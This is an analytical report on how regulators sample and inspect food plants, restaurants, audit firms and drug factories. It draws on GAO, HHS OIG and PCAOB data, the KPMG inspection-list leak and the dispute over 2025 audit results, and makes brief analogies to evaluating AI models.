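The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires the FDA to classify domestic food plants as high-risk or non-high-risk. According to GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections* (January 2025), the agency considers whether the type of food has a record of outbreaks or recalls, whether the plant has broken the rules before, and how good the plant's own safety controls are. About 17,000 plants were high-risk in late 2023. After a first cycle that allowed five years for high-risk plants and seven for others, the FDA must now inspect them at least every three and five years, respectively.

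Inspectors visit each group of plants on a fixed cycle, and the length of the cycle differs between groups. They arrive unannounced, but a plant that has just had a visit can still expect a long wait for the next.

The FDA has missed these deadlines every year since at least fiscal 2018. In fiscal 2019 it missed about 7 per cent of the high-risk plants due for inspection. The pandemic raised that share to 49 per cent in fiscal 2021 and left a backlog. In fiscal 2023, 22,414 plants were due or overdue. Inspectors completed 7,590 visits, made 3,481 unsuccessful attempts and did not try to reach the other 11,343.

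HHS OIG's *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025), a review by the health department's inspector general, covered only plants in continuous operation. The FDA had not inspected 26 per cent of the high-risk plants in three years or 34 per cent of the lower-risk plants in five. Even with a sixth year allowed for the pandemic, 21 per cent of the lower-risk plants had not been inspected. HHS OIG calculated that the FDA needs to inspect about 18,000 plants a year to keep to the schedule, but it was inspecting about 10,000. The FDA told GAO that an inspection costs an average of $28,600 at a high-risk plant and $14,900 at other plants. At those prices, 18,000 inspections would cost about $364 million a year, more than twice the $156 million the agency spent in 2023. The estimate is rough because states do some of the inspections and may do them for less.

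Nearly a third of the domestic inspections that the FDA counted towards its targets were failed attempts, often because the plant was closed for the season or had gone out of business. The sampling frame goes out of date this quickly even though registration is compulsory. Between 2017 and 2023, inspectors found more than 8,700 plants temporarily closed, and 88 per cent of those had no completed inspection later in the period.

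Foreign plants usually get advance notice, because a trip costs $38,700 on average and the FDA wants to find the plant running. Fewer than 2 per cent of foreign visits fail, but the notice also gives the plant time to prepare. The FDA makes an average of 917 foreign visits a year, against a target of 19,200 that its officials call unachievable. In 2023 the FDA estimated that the best number would be 4,695, but it lacks the staff for that too.

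Inspections found significant violations at 222 domestic food plants in 2017 and 56 in 2023, a fall from 1.8 to 0.6 per cent of those inspected. Plants may have become cleaner, inspectors may have become less thorough or more lenient, or the mix of plants may have changed. Random inspections, like the random audits the IRS uses for research, would help to distinguish these explanations. HHS OIG recommended that the FDA investigate the decline, and still lists that recommendation and three others as unimplemented. One of the others concerns follow-up. After 91 per cent of the inspections that found significant violations, the FDA did not return within six months to check that the plant had fixed them.

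States carry out about a third of routine inspections on the FDA's behalf, and their share is set to grow. The shift began in 2025 after a mass departure of FDA staff, according to National Law Review's *FDA Continues Shift of Inspections to States and Development of AI Tools* (2026). IFT's *FDA Deputy Commissioner Details Food Safety Priorities* describes a plan to hand routine inspections and sampling to the states. Under the timetable in FDA's *The BRIDGE Project*, the agency will test the arrangement until the end of 2027 and extend it nationally between 2028 and 2030. The transfer may well raise the inspection rate, but whether it maintains the detection rate depends on how consistently dozens of state agencies inspect.

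### What a Salmonella test can catch

Regulators can also test the food itself. In acceptance sampling, they pass or reject a whole batch according to the number of defects in a sample from it. For foods that people eat without further cooking, such as peanut butter, the FDA's laboratory manual calls for 30 portions of 25 grams each. The batch fails if the laboratory finds Salmonella in any of them. (The manual asks for 60 portions if the food is meant for infants or the sick, and 15 if the consumer will cook it.)

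By the same formula as for random inspections, a batch with a share p of contaminated portions passes with probability (1 − p)^30, if the test never misses. The bars trace the curve:

| Share of portions contaminated | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | ███████████████████ 97% |
| 0.5% | █████████████████ 86% |
| 1% | ███████████████ 74% |
| 2% | ███████████ 55% |
| 5% | ████ 21% |
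| 10% | █ 4% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

The plan reliably stops heavily contaminated batches but lets most lightly contaminated ones through. A ten-tonne batch contains 400,000 portions. If one in a thousand is contaminated, 400 portions could make someone ill, yet the batch passes 97 times out of 100. Doubling the sample from 30 to 60 portions lowers the pass rate only to 94 times out of 100. A 95 per cent chance of detecting the contamination would require testing 2,995 portions, which would destroy about 75 kilograms of food per batch. In practice detection is less likely than these figures suggest, because laboratory tests miss some contamination and samplers tend to take portions from the most accessible part of the batch. The same calculation applies to any test that samples outputs, including those China uses for generative AI.

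Regulators therefore inspect the process as well as the product. American rules for juice, for example, require a treatment, usually heating, that reduces the most resistant dangerous microbe by a factor of 100,000. If one portion in a thousand contains a single bacterium, the treatment leaves about one contaminated portion in 100 million. No feasible amount of testing could confirm a rate that low, but temperature and time readings are enough to check that the whole batch received the treatment. An inspector who visits once in three years can also read the temperature records for the months in between. However, staff can falsify records, and heating does not prevent later contamination.

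Product tests still help show whether the process works. FSIS uses them this way for raw chicken. A plant meets the standard for whole carcasses with up to five positives in 51 samples over a year, and a positive result doesn't by itself stop the sale of the batch. FSIS publishes how plants perform, so errors in the count matter. In January 2026 FSIS (2026) disclosed that it had published inaccurate results for multiple plants because of an omission involving about 1,100 routine poultry samples. That June it announced a pilot in which poultry plants can measure Salmonella at successive stages of production, which should show where contamination enters and which steps remove it.

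### Chicago's model for restaurant inspections

State and local authorities are responsible for inspecting restaurants. Chicago has about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 restaurants and other food businesses, and in 2015 it began using a statistical model to decide which to visit first. The model estimates the chance that an inspection will find a critical violation, meaning an immediate health hazard such as food kept at the wrong temperature. Its inputs, listed in the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, include past violations, the time since the last inspection, the age of the business, its alcohol and tobacco licences, the weather, nearby burglaries and sanitation complaints, and the inspector. The model affects only the order of routine visits, and every business still gets one.

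The city tested the model on 1,637 inspections that its staff had carried out in the usual order in September and October 2014. Analysts then reordered them on paper from highest to lowest predicted risk. Of the 258 businesses with a critical violation, inspectors had found 141 in the first half of the period. Had they followed the model's order, they would have found 178 in the first half and detected violations about seven and a half days earlier on average. The comparison assumes that a violation found on one day would also have been there on any other day in the two months.

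The city published its code and data, so outsiders could check the result. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) found that the most influential input was the inspector. The city had put its inspectors into six groups to protect their identities. The strictest group reported critical violations in 41 per cent of its inspections and the most lenient in 2 per cent. In the model, switching a restaurant from the most lenient group to the strictest multiplies its odds of a critical violation by about 17. A critical violation at the previous inspection multiplies them by at most about 1.5. In the two-month test, the model placed all 99 restaurants linked to the strictest group among the first 234 visits.

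Strict inspectors might simply have had worse restaurants. To find out, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, looked at restaurants that inspectors from different groups had visited at different times. The strictest group still reported critical violations in 40 per cent of these inspections and the most lenient in 2.5 per cent, so most of the difference came from the inspectors. To a large extent, the model was predicting who would write up a violation. (A low rate need not mean that an inspector overlooks problems, because some prefer to get the owner to fix them on the spot.)

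This casts doubt on the claimed gain. The model's schedule brings forward the strict inspectors' visits, which would leave those inspectors with nothing to do later. If the city gave some of their visits to lenient colleagues instead, it would record fewer violations. The schedule also favours the neighbourhoods where strict inspectors work. In two other parts of the city, it would have found critical violations at least ten days later than the city-wide average. Singh and colleagues got a fairer result, with a smaller gain in speed, by using the model only to order the visits within each group.

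There is little evidence that the model helped in practice either. If it led inspectors to problems sooner, visits prompted by complaints should have found fewer violations after 2015. Kannan and colleagues found that both these visits and routine ones turned up more. City staff suggested that other changes to the inspection programme could explain the increase. That is plausible, but it also means that the figures cannot show whether the model worked.

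A score based on past inspections also misses anything that has happened since the last one. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, examined eight restaurants in Santa Clara County, California, that the authorities had closed because of vermin. A score based on inspection history flagged none of them in advance. When the score also used customer reviews posted since the last inspection, which a language model had screened for hygiene problems, it flagged seven, on average 117 days before closure. But it also flagged two of about six comparison restaurants. A false alarm rate close to that would overwhelm inspectors in a county with thousands of restaurants, so the method needs a much larger trial.

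### How results vary with the inspector and the time of day

The same inspector can also be stricter on one visit than on another. Ibáñez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food safety inspections and found that inspectors reported more violations just after inspecting an unrelated business that had done badly, and fewer as the day went on. In an early version of the study, described in The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, citations fell by 3.2 per cent with each successive inspection in a day, and by 5.1 per cent when a visit was likely to make the inspector finish late. Ibáñez and Toffel estimated that better scheduling could lead inspectors to detect 11 per cent more violations without any extra visits.

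In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) found that Florida inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7 to 17.5 per cent more violations than inspectors making a second visit. Rotating inspectors is an obvious response, though it loses what the earlier inspector had learned about the restaurant.

These effects are small compared with the gap between Chicago's strictest and most lenient inspectors. All of these differences can make a risk score reflect an inspector's habits as well as the condition of the business. An authority can measure them by comparing inspectors, as the IRS does with its examiners, or by sending two inspectors to the same business. If evaluators of AI models differ as much, a ranking of developers by past results would partly reflect which evaluators they had.

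### Published grades

The best-known evidence on publishing inspection results comes from Los Angeles County, which introduced hygiene grades for restaurant windows in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 per cent. These findings made the grades a standard example of cheap and effective regulation.

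Daniel Ho has challenged both the grades and the health result. *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho's study of several American jurisdictions, found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and that in New York a restaurant's score at one inspection was a poor predictor of its score at the next. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, re-examined the fall in hospital admissions. The largest Salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles introduced grades, so admissions would have fallen anyway. Admissions fell by a similar amount in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

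Despite the criticism, the evidence that grades affect restaurants' behaviour largely holds up. Restaurants want an A and will work for one. But scores can also rise because inspectors are reluctant to withhold an A over a point or two, and the case that the grades prevented illness is now weak.

### A "superior" rating before an outbreak

In March 2008, a private auditor from AIB International rated food safety at a peanut plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". The plant belonged to the Peanut Corporation of America, which supplied large food manufacturers. Within a year, investigators had traced a Salmonella outbreak to the plant. The outbreak made more than 700 people ill in 46 states and may have contributed to nine deaths.

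According to a March 2009 New York Times report, the Peanut Corporation paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. The auditor had less than a day to inspect a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. The auditor, an expert in fresh produce, did not know that peanuts readily carry Salmonella, and the audit did not require a test for the bacteria. Nestlé, by contrast, had sent its own auditors to the Peanut Corporation's plants in 2002 and 2006 and decided not to buy from the company.

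The most important evidence was in the company's files, which showed that its own tests had found Salmonella about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008. The company shipped the products anyway, in some cases after a second test came back negative. As the pass curve shows, a negative retest is weak evidence that a product is safe, because even if 2 per cent of portions are contaminated, a new sample of 30 is more likely than not to be clean.

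One disaster cannot show how often highly rated plants are unsafe, or how much of the failure was due to the payment, the advance notice or the auditor's inexperience. Field experiments in other industries have isolated the effect of who pays the auditor. Georgia's state inspectors, who did some of their work under contract to the FDA, also missed the problem. They had visited the plant repeatedly and recorded mostly minor violations. The FDA obtained the test results only in January 2009, when people were already dying. To get them, it used a power to demand records that Congress had granted it to deal with bioterrorism.

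## Financial audits and the inspection of auditors

Financial auditors in the United States have their work inspected, whereas no public body routinely checked the work of the private auditor who rated the Georgia peanut plant "superior". A listed company must hire an outside accounting firm to examine its accounts every year, and the firm tests a sample of the company's transactions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, then inspects a sample of those audits.

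This design reduces the number of public inspectors needed, but not the number of auditors. The PCAOB inspects about 800 audits of public companies a year, while private firms carry out thousands, because every listed company needs its own audit. Some proposals for AI auditors suggest the same design, which would still require enough private auditors to examine every model it covered.

### Sampling by the dollar

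Monetary-unit sampling keeps auditors from spending most of their time on small invoices, as they would if every invoice had an equal chance of selection. It treats each dollar in an account, instead of each invoice, as a member of the population. The auditor draws dollars at random and checks the invoice each one belongs to, so an invoice's chance of selection rises with its value.

Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $20 million, the book value. The auditor decides that this figure could be up to $500,000 too high without misleading investors, an amount called the tolerable misstatement. For 95 per cent confidence, an auditor who expects to find no errors uses a factor of 3, which comes from the rule of three:

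sample size = 3 × book value ÷ tolerable misstatement = 3 × 20,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 120

For a $20 million account and a sample of 120 dollars, the sampling interval is about $166,667. The auditor picks a random starting point within the first interval and then takes every 166,667th dollar. The sample is certain to include any invoice at least that large, while a $16,667 invoice has a one in ten chance of selection and a $167 invoice about one in 1,000. If the account is overstated by $500,000, 2.5 per cent of its dollars are false, and the chance that 120 random dollars miss all of them is 0.975^120, or just under 5 per cent.

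An auditor who finds an error has to scale it up. Suppose an invoice recorded at $10,000 should have been $8,000. A fifth of the recorded amount is wrong, so the auditor assumes the same fraction of the whole interval it represents is wrong and projects an error of about $33,000. The upper limit on the total error rises from $500,000, the limit for a sample with no errors, to about $558,000. That exceeds the tolerable misstatement, so the auditor has to test more invoices or ask the company to correct the account. An auditor who expects a few errors therefore starts with a larger sample.

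The method suits any population in which a few members matter far more than the rest. For AI models, the number of users could take the place of dollars.

### What the auditor's sample misses

Monetary-unit sampling cannot select a debt that the company never recorded, because that debt has no dollars in the books. The method is therefore better at catching overstated assets than hidden debts. Auditors look for hidden debts in other ways, such as by checking what the company paid shortly after the end of the year.

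Concealed fraud is harder to detect, because an auditor can select a false item and still accept it. In the example, 120 selections have a 95 per cent chance of including a false invoice. If the auditor accepts forged paperwork four times out of five, the chance of discovering the fraud is only about 45 per cent.

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in bank accounts in Asia, probably did not exist. EY had approved the company's financial statements for years. The auditor's mistake was accepting false evidence about the balance, not failing to sample it, since any method weighted by value would have selected a balance that large.

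External auditors detected only 3 per cent of the frauds in the 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, while tips exposed 43 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to auditors, because many of the frauds were thefts by employees that were too small to make a company's accounts misleading, and audits are not designed to find those.

### How the PCAOB chooses audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if they audit 100 or fewer. In 2024, the annual group had 14 firms, and the board inspected 171 firms in all, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

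Inspectors visit a firm on a known cycle, but the firm does not know which of its audits they will examine. From 2022 to 2024, inspectors selected 74 to 78 per cent of the audits they reviewed at annually inspected firms based on risk, and 16 to 21 per cent at random. A special team that looks into emerging problems, such as how auditors assess a company's use of AI, chose the rest. The risk factors include the state of the company's industry, its market value and its inspection history. Occasionally, inspectors pick an audit from an earlier year purely to be unpredictable.

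Inspectors then choose which parts of the audit to examine. They mostly choose difficult ones, such as estimates of a complicated asset's value, but also include some routine areas. From 2022 to 2024, between 10 and 15 per cent of the routine areas they examined had a deficiency, so a firm could not safely neglect these areas.

The PCAOB's procedures for 2026 give an audit firm no opportunity to limit or influence what inspectors choose to review. If a firm could steer inspectors away from its weakest audits, it could get good inspection results without improving, and the people working on those audits would face no risk of inspection.

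The inspectors read the audit firm's working papers and interview the audit team. If they think they have found a deficiency, they describe it to the firm in writing, and the firm can reply before the board decides what to publish. The most serious findings concern audits in which the firm approved the accounts, or the company's internal financial controls, without enough evidence. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one such finding.

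A finding of this kind does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, which argues the profession's case, reports that only one of the 312 audits that the board reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. But inspectors are poorly placed to discover wrong accounts, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements and have no direct access to its managers or books. If managers deceived the auditor with forged papers, those same papers are in the file. Inspections can therefore catch careless auditing, but they miss much of the fraud that auditors miss.

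### The list that KPMG obtained

KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, had poor inspection results in the early 2010s. In 2014 inspectors found serious deficiencies in more than half of the KPMG audits they examined. The next year the firm hired a PCAOB official who brought confidential information, including a list of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Another PCAOB employee later leaked the lists for 2016 and 2017. Senior people at KPMG used the 2016 list to organise a second review of the audits on it, and in some cases staff revised the files before the inspectors saw them.

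A partner who had received a tip reported the scheme in early 2017. KPMG informed the authorities and dismissed six people, including the head of its audit practice. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. The penalty also covered cheating by KPMG staff on training exams.

A firm that has the list of audits to be inspected can repair those 50 or so and leave the others as they are. Inspection then doesn't measure the quality of the other audits or deter anyone from doing them badly. Nobody has established how much the leaks improved KPMG's inspection results, but people at the firm risked their careers to get the leaked information.

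Firms can also legally guess which audits will be inspected. Demetrios Logothetis, who became chair of the PCAOB in February 2026 and had earlier spent 40 years at EY, told a group of investors that firms work out which clients inspectors are likely to consider risky and send "an army of people" to go over those files (Soyoung Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). The board helps them by publishing its priorities each year. This is useful up to a point, because it directs effort to the audits where a failure would do most harm. However, the more closely a firm's idea of risk matches the board's, the more a risk-based inspection resembles an announced one. Firms cannot prepare selectively for audits that the board picks at random.

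The PCAOB has also reduced the time firms have to tidy up and complete the audit file after issuing a report. A rule that took effect in stages from the end of 2024 shortened it from 45 days to 14.

### What the deficiency rates measure

Audit deficiency rates rose after the pandemic and then fell sharply. The 2025 figures come from *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

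| Firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39%, later revised to 38% | 23% |
| Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Smaller American firms inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 35% | 26%, later revised to 24% | 26% |

Inspectors chose most of the audits for their apparent risk and then examined the riskiest parts, so the 39 per cent for 2024 does not describe American audits in general. The total also gives a lot of weight to small firms. The Big Four audit about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value, but they performed fewer than a third of the audits the board inspected in 2024.

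The random picks are a better guide to average quality. In 2024, 19 per cent of them had a serious deficiency, compared with 37 per cent of the risk-based picks. In 2023 the two rates were almost the same, at 39 and 40 per cent. The board's criteria may have been poor that year, or the firms may have anticipated the risk-based picks and put their best work into them.

The random sample probably contained fewer than 100 audits in each year, so each rate has a margin of error of around ten percentage points either way. Even so, between 2023 and 2024 the rate halved among randomly selected audits but barely changed among those selected for risk. This suggests that ordinary audits improved more than the headline figures implied, and that difficult ones improved less.

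Comparisons between firms are even less reliable. Inspectors examined 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025 and found serious deficiencies in three at EY and eight at KPMG, or 5 and 13 per cent (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). If these had been random samples, the plausible range for each firm's overall deficiency rate would have been about 1 to 13 per cent for EY and 6 to 23 per cent for KPMG. These ranges overlap too much to rank the two firms reliably on one year's results.

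### The dispute over the 2025 results

The PCAOB published the Big Four's 2025 inspection results in August 2026. By then, the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would have abolished the board, though the Senate removed that provision. The SEC had also replaced most of the board's members and cut its budget. George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, questioned the results in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog.

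Kramer first rules out luck. EY's deficiency rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in a year, and Kramer puts the odds of a fall that large happening by chance at one in 6,000, or one in 14,000 for the Big Four together. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* gives the underlying counts, which add up to 50 deficient audits out of 255 in 2024 and 20 out of 256 in 2025. A standard test on those counts gives odds of the same order. EY's fall was the most striking of the four, so its figure slightly overstates the evidence against chance, but not by enough to make chance a good explanation.

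Kramer acknowledges that the calculation cannot identify the cause. Better audits, more lenient inspectors or a selection of easier audits would each produce a tiny probability.

Kramer also argues that the fall was too steep. Had the trend since 2022 continued, the Big Four's rate would have been about 17 per cent, or 14 per cent ignoring 2022. Progress usually slows as a rate approaches zero, but here it accelerated. However, a line through two or three points is a weak forecast, and the size of the fall depends on the starting year. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) gives the Big Four's rate as 12 per cent in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2021. Measured from 2020, much of the recent fall reverses a temporary rise.

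The third argument is that the four reports carried different dates in 2026, after all carrying the same date in 2025. The reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Firms can challenge a draft report before the board, and then ask the SEC to review the final version. Kramer suspects that one or more firms persuaded the board to remove findings that its staff had proposed. There is no direct evidence of this, and Kramer calls the idea speculative. The law keeps the whole process confidential, so the board could not easily rebut the suspicion even if it were false.

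The firms say that their audits got better. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. To explain the 2024 results, PCAOB staff pointed to more in-person work, more training for junior auditors and closer supervision, much of which firms had introduced in 2023. The timing also counts against the idea that the new board manufactured the improvement, because the acting chair reported better preliminary results in September 2025, five months before Logothetis took office.

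The rate at the smaller annually inspected firms fell from 52 to 18 per cent, a bigger drop than the Big Four's, which suggests that the board was not simply protecting the largest and most influential firms. EY's investment cannot explain the drop at these smaller firms. A common cause is likely when so many different firms improve in the same year, and one possibility is that inspectors changed what they count as serious. However, the rate for foreign members of global networks rose slightly, which suggests that inspectors did not become more lenient with all firms.

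Two comparisons offer Kramer some support. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the share of inspected audits with problems rose by one percentage point in 2025 in a survey of audit regulators around the world. In the United States, the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before its previous chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Fewer punishments do not prove that inspectors were finding fewer problems, however, because different staff handle enforcement and cases take a long time.

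Some of the improvement is probably real, since it began under the previous board and showed up in the random picks of 2024. It is unclear how much of the further fall in 2025 is real, and Logothetis has said the PCAOB is still trying to identify the causes. To find out, current inspectors could grade a batch of audits from 2023 without knowing the original results. If they found far fewer serious deficiencies than their predecessors had, that would mean the standard had changed. Firms must keep their working papers for seven years, so the material still exists.

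### Whether inspection improves audits

To study the effects of PCAOB inspections, researchers have mostly relied on differences in when and where inspections happened to occur. Field experiments in other industries have assigned auditors at random, but the PCAOB has never randomly exempted accounting firms from inspection to create a comparison group.

Foreign companies listed in the United States must use auditors registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients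 also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The differences applied to all auditors the PCAOB could inspect, whether or not it had yet done so, so they are evidence of general deterrence. But countries that admit American inspectors may also differ from the rest in other ways that affect audits.

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used the staggered start of auditor inspections in the United States to study their effects. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits once a company's auditor became subject to inspection. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more, but not necessarily that the figures were more accurate.

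*Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) found that foreign auditors gained 4 to 6 per cent in market share from uninspected rivals after the PCAOB published its inspection report on them. Inspection therefore has some commercial value to a competent firm, which helps explain how the regime can deter anything with such small fines. Penalties in audit cases came to $17.6 million in 2025, while the Big Four earn tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States.

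Evidence of specific deterrence comes from Aobdia's *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (2018), which used the board's confidential records of individual inspections. After inspectors found a serious deficiency in an audit, firms put more work into that audit and into uninspected audits by the same offices. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox studied a narrower improvement in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017). Where inspectors had criticised a firm's testing of clients' financial controls more often, the firm became more likely to report weak controls at companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong.

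The studies all found that inspection helps, but each measured quality indirectly, through warnings, profits or hours worked. None of them can show how many accounting failures the PCAOB has prevented.

### Inspecting the system or the individual audit

Logothetis wants PCAOB staff to start inspections with a firm's quality-control system, meaning the way it accepts clients, assigns and pays partners, supervises work and corrects mistakes. At present, staff choose a sample of the firm's audits and draw conclusions about the firm from them. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* reports that staff would still review individual audits, mainly to confirm how the system works in practice.

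There is a good statistical argument for this. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits and three of them will fail disastrously. If inspectors choose 64 at random, they have an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. A fault in the firm's system, such as letting partners overrule its technical experts, could cause all three failures, and inspectors can detect it without finding any of those audits. Logothetis blames that fault for the failure of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. The chair also compares the PCAOB to the Federal Aviation Administration, which checks an airline's maintenance records and procedures. The comparison is incomplete because aviation inspectors also examine individual aircraft.

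Food inspectors can rely on a juice plant's temperature records because laboratories have measured how heat kills bacteria. An accounting firm's procedures are a much less reliable guide to the quality of its audits. Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another's quality-control systems. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review, which Andersen announced about a month after Enron went bankrupt.

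The plan could also weaken the rule that firms may not influence which audits are inspected. Logothetis described a firm's own risk assessment of its clients as a roadmap for inspectors, who would add their own judgement. If a firm rated a troubled client as safe, inspectors might be less likely to choose that audit. Discussion papers by the board's staff go further. According to Starling Insights' *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (2026), firms that seem to pose less risk could face smaller samples, and inspectors could rely on some of the firms' own testing. The board has not adopted these ideas.

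Shifting the focus of inspections from individual audits to firms' quality-control systems could also leave investors with less information and firms with less reason to worry about their reputations, unless Congress changes the law. The PCAOB's public reports include deficiencies in individual audits, but by law it must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality-control system secret for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problem to the PCAOB's satisfaction within that time. The chance to keep criticisms secret does give firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly.

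The plan depends on a new quality-control standard that takes effect on 15 December 2026. The PCAOB (2026) amended the standard in September to reduce its cost to firms. If the board then cuts the number of audits it picks at random, it will lose its best way to check whether a firm with a well-designed quality-control system also does good audits.

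## Drug factory inspections

The FDA also inspects the factories that make medicines for the American market. Until 2012, the law required it to visit domestic factories every two years but set no interval for foreign ones. That year, the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act replaced the interval with a single risk-based schedule for domestic and foreign factories. The FDA had been ranking factories by risk since fiscal 2005, so the Act largely confirmed its practice, but it also removed the two-year deadline. The FDA has legal targets for inspecting food plants, so anyone can check whether it has fallen behind, but without such targets for drug factories, delays only lengthen the gaps between visits.

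### From risk score to visiting list

FDA's *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2018), a staff manual since updated, explains how the agency's drug centre scores the sites in its catalogue. The score depends on the type of product, because a contaminated sterile injection is more dangerous than a contaminated tablet, and on how many patients use it. It also depends on whether the site makes drugs or only packages or tests them, the site's compliance history, the time since its last routine inspection, recalls and defect reports, and any inspections by trusted foreign regulators.

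In 2022 Congress added the compliance history of a factory's country or region to the risk factors the FDA considers. This helps the FDA judge factories it has rarely visited, but it also raises the risk score of a well-run factory whose neighbours have poor records.

Wan (2023), in *How are FARs/BPDRs utilized within Site Selection Model (SSM)*, groups the factors into six components. The manual does not give their weights, so suppose that each is worth up to five points and that the FDA can visit three of these five invented sites:

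| Site | Compliance history | Product | Site type | Time since visit | Recalls and defects | Patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sterile injections | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| B: tablets, no recent visit | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| C: packaging | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| D: tablets, several recalls | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| E: packaging, never inspected | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

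Inspectors would visit D, B and A if they went by score alone. But the FDA gives priority to any site that has never had a routine inspection, whatever its score, so E takes A's place. The next year, A's score rises by one point to 18 because of the extra wait. If the visits changed only the time since inspection, D would fall to 16, B to 13 and E to 3, and A would top the list.

Prioritizing new sites makes sense because a site with no inspection history has no recorded violations to raise its risk score. Citeline's *Warning Letters Mount As FDA Completes Initial Inspections Of Under-The-Radar Facilities* reported that the FDA was more likely to find serious problems at factories it had never inspected.

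Considering the time since the last visit partly substitutes for random selection, because even a low-risk site eventually moves up the list. However, the manual includes no random picks, so the FDA cannot use these inspections to estimate how common violations are across all factories. The routine list also leaves out sites where the last inspection found violations serious enough for regulatory action, because enforcement staff decide when to reinspect them.

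### How many factories the FDA reaches

In January 2024 the FDA's catalogue contained 1,980 domestic drug sites and 2,763 foreign ones, including 592 in India and 487 in China. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) gives the number of inspections before and after the pandemic, including those that the FDA carries out before approving a drug:

| Fiscal year | United States | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
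| 2019 | 694 | 977 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 376 | 374 | 750 |
| 2021 | 306 | 59 | 365 |
| 2022 | 487 | 276 | 763 |
| 2023 | 444 | 621 | 1,065 |

The recovery has continued, but the figures are hard to compare. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 1,248 routine and for-cause inspections in fiscal 2025, up from 972 the year before. (A for-cause inspection follows a complaint or other sign of trouble.) On a similar measure, FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* puts the 2019 total at over 1,300. Nearly all of the latest increase was in the United States, where inspections rose from 432 to 702. Some of that increase may come from a change in counting, because the report for the first time included 1,704 sites that make medical gases such as oxygen, which brought its catalogue to 5,953 sites.

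The catalogue needs constant correction. About 1,000 of the 5,999 sites that the FDA now counts for fiscal 2021 were no longer in it by fiscal 2025. Some had registered to make hand sanitiser during the pandemic and left when demand fell.

The pandemic also left a backlog of inspections. Fortune (2024) published an Associated Press analysis showing that the FDA had not returned to about 2,000 factories since before the pandemic, or 42 per cent of the currently registered factories that it had previously inspected. The FDA keeps its list of factories to visit confidential, so the reporters reconstructed the backlog from public inspection records. Most of the overdue factories were American, but more than 340 were in India and China, according to ABC News' *5 takeaways from AP's report on the big backlog of uninspected drug*. The FDA's guidelines treat five years without an inspection as a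 significant risk.

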